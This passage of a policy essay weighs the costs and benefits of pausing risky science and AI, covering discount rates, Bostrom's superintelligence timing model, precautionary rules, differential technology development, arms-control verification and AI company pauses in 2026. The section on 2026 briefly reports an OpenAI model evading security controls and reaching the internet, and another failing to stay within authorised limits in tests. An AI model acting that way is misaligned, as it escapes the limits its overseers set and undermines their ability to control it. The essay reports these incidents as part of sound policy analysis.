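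With the experts' forecasts, a modest concern for the future is enough to make a pause the better choice. Clancy calculates that this holds at any discount rate below about 1.4 per cent a year, if incomes kept growing by 1 per cent. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended a lower rate, 1.1 per cent, for the most distant effects. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the discount rate would have to be below about 0.05 per cent for a pause to be better.

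Very optimistic views of the future can reverse the verdict even with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy considers a one-in-a-trillion chance that people settle the galaxy, which might multiply the population a billionfold for billions of years. In expectation, that chance is worth at least a million years of present welfare, far above 91,000. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should pause science for even a tiny reduction in risk. But if the one-in-a-trillion figure were a thousand times too high, the expected value would be only 1,000 years. Because that figure is a guess, policy should not depend on it if there is any other way to decide.

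Clancy favours faster science. He thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because the people most worried about AI also gave unusually high odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they are pessimistic in general.

Clancy also considers that a pause might come too late. The knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic may already be in published papers, and advances in AI may be about to make it usable. In that case, stopping science for a year would not delay the perils, and people would lose the gains in health and income from that science without becoming safer. He thinks this scenario is as likely as not if the experts are right about the danger.

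Faster science might also shorten the perils, if researchers responded to engineered pandemics as they have to earlier threats. US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again when people feared bioterrorism, and about 5 per cent of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid. But faster science would also start the perils sooner. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of the present era ending, the perils last about 50 years on average, so starting them a year early adds about 2 per cent to the time at risk. To offset this, faster science would have to cut the extinction risk in every year of the perils by about 2 per cent, and Clancy roughly estimates that the cut would be 0.26 per cent.

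He multiplies a 25 per cent chance that the experts are right, a 50 per cent chance that it is not too late, and a 50 per cent chance that science cannot speed humanity to safety, which gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He does not turn this into an overall verdict because he distrusts models so far from experience. Multiplying the 6 per cent by the experts' estimate of extinction risk implies that a year of science adds about 0.0014 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Since the year's benefits are worth nearly 3 per cent of a year's welfare, a pause would still be better for anyone who valued the future at more than about 2,000 years of welfare.

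These figures are for an average year of science, and few people propose stopping all of it. Restraining only a small, dangerous part would sacrifice much less. If 1 per cent of research produced half of the extinction risk, pausing only that research would sacrifice about 0.02 per cent of a year's welfare. Using the experts' forecasts, it would cut the risk by about 0.011 percentage points, so the pause would be worthwhile if the future were worth more than about two years of welfare. In a similar spirit, Clancy recommends funding faster science and paying separately for measures that reduce its dangers. He accepts that some fields, such as gain-of-function research, are unusually risky and need separate treatment.

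### Getting rich enough to be safe

Economists have studied the same trade-off in models of growth. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones argues that people value safety more as they get richer. Someone with plenty of food and a comfortable home gains little from another 1 per cent of income but still has a whole life to lose. Clancy notes that growth in this model is harmful only because it competes with safety for researchers, and that a rich society should move some of them from growth to safety.

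The share of research devoted to health has risen for decades, as Jones's model predicts, but this is weak evidence that societies will spend enough to prevent extinction. People buy medical care for themselves and their families, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe also protects countries that pay nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a world where a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, and finds that faster growth can still make humanity safer. The danger is greatest when people can build weapons that could destroy them but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth gets them through that period sooner.

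For example, a slow-growing world might spend 100 years in danger with a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, for a total risk of 9.5 per cent. A faster-growing world might spend only 50 years in danger, at 0.15 per cent a year, for a total of 7.2 per cent. Faster growth is safer here because it halves the time in danger but raises the yearly risk by only half. If it more than doubled the yearly risk, slow growth would be safer.

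Aschenbrenner's argument works best for dangers that last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as the danger of nuclear war between armed rivals. It does not work if the danger comes from each new discovery. If 100 inventions each had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent whether people made them in 50 years or 100. Going slower might even reduce the risk, because people would have longer to prepare for each invention.

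According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, that growth stops when people switch it off, and that a year of life has the value Clancy gives it. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, people should run the AI for about 80 years, accepting a 55 per cent chance of extinction to become about 2,000 times as rich. But if higher income could never make a year of life more than one and a half times as good as it is now, they should stop after about 13 years, after accepting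 a 12 per cent risk. Both assumptions about welfare look reasonable for small changes in income, and nobody has data on people 2,000 times as rich as today's average.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths as well as raising incomes, because longer life loses value more slowly than extra income does.

### When to launch superintelligence

Longer life is central to Bostrom's paper. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life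 expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That threshold depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. With 1,400 years and a 3 per cent discount rate, it would be about 44 per cent, because most of the extra years are far away. Many people would also refuse a coin toss between death and twice as many years, even though the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

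The more useful part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. The appendix to the online version gives the best delay for different starting risks. In the table below, the discount rate is 3 per cent and life after the launch is longer but no better in quality.

| Yearly fall in the remaining AI risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
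|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, most of the benefit of waiting comes within a few years, and if it does not improve at all, a delay achieves nothing.

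Bostrom thinks the most useful time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing how it will behave, so a month of delay would improve safety more than a month of delay now. In his models, the best choice is often to pause for a few months or years at that stage. He also finds that a policy of launching only once tests go well is better than a launch date set in advance.

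All of this considers only people who are alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the risk of humanity dying out from other causes while it waits. In the table's case where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's model is 2.6 years, with a risk of about 15 per cent at launch. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other causes carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. The assumptions about AI are the same in both cases, but the second delay is 11 times as long because individual deaths no longer count as a reason to hurry.

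Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. The conflict between these two points of view is therefore inherent in the problem. People alive now also have different interests, since the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch and healthy young people risk less by waiting.

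In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. Haggstrom also thinks that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

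In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. These statements answer the charge that he has forgotten future generations, but they also mean that the 97 per cent threshold is not an argument for rushing. At most, it shows that people alive today would lose a great deal from a delay, which anyone proposing one should acknowledge.

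The point about consent is good, but it also applies to delay. Someone with a fatal illness has not agreed to wait 29 years for a possible cure. But a delay leaves people with the risks they already had, while a failed launch would kill billions who might never have heard of the decision.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on there being no other route to much longer lives. He accepts that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is. If it is reasonably likely, funding research on ageing would reduce the benefits lost by restraining AI.

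### Rules that avoid the sums

Because so much depends on the value of the future, a rule that doesn't require estimating it is appealing. The best known is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is sensible but weak, because it keeps governments from waiting for proof but doesn't specify how much they should give up. A stronger version blocks a technology until innovators show that it is safe.

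The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong version forbids everything, including restraint. Blocking a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. People who think precaution gives a clear answer are usually considering only one of the risks. In Baum's second gamble, an extreme case, the principle forbids launching AGI because it isn't safe, but also forbids refusing to launch it, because that leaves humanity with a 60 per cent chance of extinction.

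Sunstein still proposed a form of precaution for catastrophes. Regulators should take worst cases seriously even when they are unlikely, and pay extra to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, as long as this does not require giving up too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own.

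The rule works well for mirror bacteria, since making them could be disastrous and forgoing them would sacrifice little benefit. It works less well for AI if extinction is possible with or without restraint, because the worst outcomes are then equally bad and regulators have to ask which is more likely. The condition about lost benefits also brings back part of the comparison that the rule was supposed to avoid, since someone has to decide how much loss is too much.

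Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues offer a stricter test in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply precaution only where the harm could be both systemic (spreading through a whole connected system) and ruinous (allowing no recovery). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for local harm, because people elsewhere survive and can learn from it. They argue that it fails for ruin, because later gains can't make up for extinction and because a small risk taken repeatedly becomes a large one. The risk builds up quickly over ten rounds of Baum's first gamble, and much more slowly at the experts' figure of 0.023 per cent a year, where the chance of extinction reaches 50 per cent after about 3,000 years.

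Separating systemic from local harm helps to sort technologies. An accident at a fusion plant would be local, so governments can weigh it against the benefits in the usual way. A self-replicating organism or computer program could do systemic harm. But the test depends on judging correctly which harms could spread. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops and concluded that these needed much stricter limits, a conclusion many biologists reject. It is also easy to imagine a path to ruin. Some people feared that particle colliders would destroy the planet, and if any such story were enough to trigger the rule, it would block a great deal of harmless research. Deciding which stories to dismiss requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

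Taleb and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule would paralyse people, since even crossing the road carries risk. They answer that the rule doesn't apply there because one pedestrian's death doesn't endanger humanity. This answer deals with everyday risks but not with the harder version of Sunstein's objection, in which delay could itself be ruinous.

One reply to that version is that the existing world, unlike a new technology, has a track record. Modern humans have survived for about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 50,000 chance of wiping them out each year, they would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk is probably lower. This evidence is somewhat weakened because survivors always look back on a record of survival, but it is still a reason to place the burden of proof on the new technology. However, the record provides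 almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years, or from engineered pandemics. The reply fails if these account for most of the risk that a new technology could remove.

Another reply is to prefer whichever choice is easier to undo. People can end a delay if it turns out to be a mistake, but they cannot reverse extinction. This favours delay when the danger from other sources builds up slowly and somebody is using the time to reduce the risk. It favours acting sooner when a threat is close and the new technology is the best defence against it, as with a vaccine during a pandemic that could kill billions. To tell which case applies, people have to estimate how fast each risk is changing, even if they never put a value on the distant future.

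## Whether restraint can hold and what forms it takes

A delay that seems worthwhile in theory may still fail because the people it should bind continue their work anyway. It can even make the world more dangerous.

### How restraint backfires

When one company or country stops developing a dangerous technology, its rivals can continue, and they may hire its staff and win its customers. The most careful developers also tend to stop first, because they take the danger most seriously. Even under a ban that covers everyone, some people may continue in secret, where outsiders cannot spot their mistakes.

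When careful developers abandon a risky technology, the effect on overall risk depends on how much of their work less careful developers take over. Suppose careful developers run three projects, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and less careful developers run seven, each with a 3 per cent chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.24. If the careful developers stop and nobody replaces them, it falls to 0.21, but if the others take over all three projects, it rises to 0.30. Stopping increases the expected number of disasters if the others take over more than one of the three. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a careful developer's decision persuades others to stop too.

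### Von Neumann's objection

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could restrain harmful technologies for long while leaving the rest alone. He thought the industrial revolution had stayed manageable because it could spread over new territory, and that the Earth was now running out of room. Weapons could already destroy a country faster than anyone could devise a defence.

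In passages that Clancy quotes, von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He estimated that military science can be kept secret for perhaps five years, and that a division of subjects into useful and harmful would break down within ten. He thought that only ending all technological progress would be enough in the long run, and he could hardly imagine modern civilisation accepting that. According to *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, his own remedy was a long series of "small, correct decisions".

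Clancy replies that a few years may be enough. If advanced AI is likely to transform the world soon, having a defence five years before the threat it counters could matter a great deal.

Von Neumann's argument also holds better for knowledge than for materials. The physics of the bomb did not stay secret, but governments still restrict enriched uranium and plutonium, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. When a dangerous use requires something scarce, people can restrict its supply even if they cannot separate dangerous ideas from useful ones.

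### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002. It is compatible with much of von Neumann's point, since it doesn't require anyone to block a technology forever. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* connects it with Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Even if that is true, people can still change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, if people had developed vaccines before they began making long sea voyages, they might have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas.

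*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends considering whether to delay technologies that increase risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as do the electronic locks the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the source of the danger. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels.

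The locks also show what can go wrong when safety is added late. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented them and took years to install them properly, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

The approach works only if people can foresee which technologies will be dangerous and influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

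Attempts to predict a technology's effects have a mixed record. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers used a translation of his book when designing a stealth bomber. But Sandberg argues that prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves steadily or spreads slowly.

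The evidence that people can speed up a technology is stronger than the evidence that they can slow one down. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each probably brought their goal forward by at least a decade, but few projects could match their budgets. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by about 89 per cent. A government that pays for early panels therefore makes later ones cheaper for everyone. Slowing research is harder. When the US government restricted its funding for embryonic stem cell research, private funders and individual states paid for it instead.

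Speeding up protection also reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one funder may be enough for a successful defence, while a successful delay usually needs nearly everyone to take part. If ten funders each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising a valuable defensive project, the chance that at least one supports it is 97 per cent. An earlier version of *Differential technology development* adds that the approach may still help after a harmful technology has started to spread.

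### Defence that feeds offence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related idea called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name stands for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted people to build technologies, such as air filters, vaccines and more secure software, that make defence easier without giving a central authority more power. This would reduce the need for Bostrom's universal surveillance, and with it the danger of permanent tyranny.

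Buterin did not rule out restraint. In 2025 he suggested that the largest AI computers should need regular permission from international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

The main objection to defensive acceleration is that defensive work often helps attackers too. Some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, but Sandberg points out that these would bring their own biological risks. Some critics say that training AI models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made chatbots so much more useful that it attracted more money to the AI race.

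Research that speeds up both a danger and the protection against it shortens the time people are exposed only if it speeds up the protection more. Suppose a danger will arrive in 10 years and the protection in 12, leaving people exposed for 2 years. A research programme that brings the protection forward by 3 years and the danger by 1 closes the gap, because both then arrive in 9 years. A programme that everyone working on it calls defensive would still widen the gap to 3 years if it brought the protection forward by 1 year and the danger by 2.

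Funders can reduce this problem by choosing protections that limit the harm directly, such as air filters. A better method of controlling AI systems has less predictable effects, because companies may respond by building more powerful systems sooner. It could still be worth funding, but funders shouldn't assume that it only affects safety.

### When rival states can check each other

Restraint between rival states usually depends on whether each can tell if the other is cheating. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain when this is possible and ask whether states that distrust each other can agree on arms control. Tucker's governability ratings instead concern whether officials can enforce a rule at all.

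Vaynman and Volpe's account depends on two features of a technology, its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when military and civilian versions look different, follow different paths of development, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. When integration is high, a close look reveals more military and commercial secrets. The worst combination, called the "dead zone", is low distinguishability and high integration, because states need intrusive inspections but can't allow them without revealing too many secrets.

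The test covered 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. The table shows how many cases in each category led to some kind of agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| **High integration** | 16 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

Three of the 16 agreements were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. Even so, the results strongly suggest that distinguishability matters. The evidence on integration is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as having few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they classify chemistry as low in integration and biology as high. Both chemical and biological weapons are covered by treaties, but only the chemical treaty includes inspections. If chemistry were also classified as high in integration, the figures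 for technologies that are hard to distinguish would be 2 of 5 and 2 of 6, almost no difference.

**Nuclear material** for civilian use is hard to distinguish from material for weapons, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little else of value. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only about nuclear technology. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that they weren't building a bomb. Fusion plants should be easier to inspect than fission plants, since uranium in the blanket around a fusion plant's plasma has no innocent purpose.

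**Biology** was still a niche technology in 1925, when states agreed to ban the use of biological weapons in war. Others could observe such use. Biology has since become important to medicine, farming and industry, and it is hard to tell from a microbe what its owner intends to do with it. States did agree in 1972 to ban the weapons themselves, but they set up no system for checking compliance.

**AI** is likely to be in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe expect formal limits on its military use to fail. A military system's code may look like a civilian system's, and letting inspectors examine it could expose many of a government's other systems. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not prevent extinction.

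Some limits on AI may be enforceable even if inspectors cannot tell military from civilian use. A ban on training runs above a certain size, for example, would cover both. The largest runs also need big, expensive data centres, which are easier to find than a laboratory. Inspectors would still have to learn what the chips were doing without learning too much else, and the threshold would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power. The rule would do little after a model's release, since open models follow the best closed ones within months.

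Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets were not, so satellites could tell them apart and the two sides could limit missiles without inspections. In space technology, the two uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Engineers might be able to make AI easier to inspect, for example with chips that reveal only how much computing they have done.

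### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in July 1974, at the request of the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues. Berg's group worried, for instance, that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause ended in February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, though a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared.

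As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. This was easier because only a few laboratories could do the work, companies had little at stake and most American researchers depended on one funder. The scientists were also giving up only months of work, not the whole field. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a small profession can stop briefly while it works out safety rules, but much weaker evidence that rival companies or governments would give up something they badly want.

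The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

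Vaynman and Volpe's account predicts this kind of failure. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it was complying. States later spent years negotiating a system of checks, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

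The convention had some value, and Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons has helped limit their spread. But the Soviet programme shows why the absence of known violations is poor evidence that a ban is working, since someone in 1985 could reasonably have listed the convention as a success.

### How often restraint has worked

Looking at other cases, Sandberg finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, the rewards are high, or many different groups are involved. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because few people want it. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but people could copy the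 code anywhere. Sandberg says that none of the bans he looked at was watertight.

AI meets only the first of these conditions, and it does so at the training stage, where the largest runs need visible facilities. Demand for AI is enormous, and many companies and governments are involved.

The AI researcher Katja Grace is more optimistic about restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she objects to the common belief that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Her examples of restraint include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, which US regulators kept out of human trials for decades. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people tend to assume.

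These surveys show that restraint sometimes happens, but they can't show how often attempts at it succeed. A list of 50 abandoned technologies could come from 60 attempts, a success rate of 83 per cent, or from 1,000, a rate of 5 per cent. Searches for examples of restraint will also turn up technologies that were unprofitable or didn't work. Sandberg counts the ban on military weather control as a success, but he notes that the technology was unreliable anyway. Some apparent successes may have failed in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention did before 1992, or may be delays that haven't ended yet.

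There is also an opposite bias, because historians write more about inventions that changed the world than about ones that people quietly abandoned. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of the problem by trying to include every military technology, whether or not it led to an agreement. An equally complete list of civilian technologies would be more useful than a longer list of cases where restraint succeeded.

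### AI companies and restraint in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a rival might take over the work if Anthropic paused. But the pledge was most needed when Anthropic had no such lead, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

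Anthropic still held some work back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. So a company may show restraint without a binding promise, but nobody can rely on it in advance.

OpenAI paused training only after something had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them evaded security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position. Reuters reported the same month that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had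 not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions are evidence that a leading company can stop at short notice, even with a great deal of money at stake, but waiting for an incident before stopping works only if the first serious one is survivable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace should slow. President Trump disagreed, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He still signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that month on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

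*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that only legislation can ensure wide compliance with a slowdown. Without a law, a joint slowdown by companies might also count as illegal collusion, and according to the article, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, opposes slowing down.

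### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that over 100 more staff are moving. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

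Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic was also still releasing products, including two new models in November. But it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October legal filing. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay credible, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing is fair evidence that the company delayed something, but there is little evidence about how much safer the delay will make the model.

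Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed.

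Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead would last, and would therefore require an agreement with China. He wants an immediate pause on AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail because China is determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

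Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a few months, American companies could use part of their lead to do it and still stay ahead. If it takes ten years, their lead would be too short, and the choice would be between an international agreement and accepting a higher risk. Nobody knows how long it will take, so it makes sense to start negotiating before companies have used up the lead.

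### Bans without an end and pauses with conditions

A ban with no end date suits a technology that few people need. Armies lost little by giving up blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle. The same reasoning largely applies to mirror life. For a technology with large benefits, such as AI, the pressure to end a ban grows each year, and people have more reason to cheat if they expect to lose those benefits permanently than if they expect to get them later.

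A pause with a stated exit condition gives developers a reason to do the safety work, since that is how they get to resume, but also a reason to claim that they have finished it. The last row of the table is Amodei's proposal for a law.

| Measure | What stops | When it can resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Certain experiments with combined DNA | After a conference on safety | The scientists, and then their funder |
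| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | When it is confident in its extra safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | January, or later if safeguards fall short | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's trial rule | Using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones | 14 days after training | Anthropic |
| Proposed law | The same, for all leading developers | After about 60 to 90 days, or longer | A regulator |

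A delay that ends on a fixed date is easy to check, but the date may arrive before the work is safe. If the delay ends only when a condition is met, it can drag on, or the company judging the condition can lose patience and end it early. Anthropic's delay sensibly has both a date and a condition, but Anthropic sets the condition and judges whether it has been met. Independent evaluators with the right to publish their findings would make the delay much more convincing.

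The proposed waiting period is meant to limit how fast AI systems can help to build their successors. If a new generation takes a year to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 16 to 25 per cent. If AI cut development to 60 days, the same wait would at least double the time between generations. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while progress is slow, and most when people have the least time to react. These figures assume that developers can't do other useful work during the wait, and such work would weaken the rule.

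OpenAI has proposed conditions based on ability instead of time. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as developers prove their safeguards at each level. They suggest measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. Companies could easily evade a limit that each measured in its own way.

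Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can hold the company to that only if it specifies in advance what evidence would change its mind.
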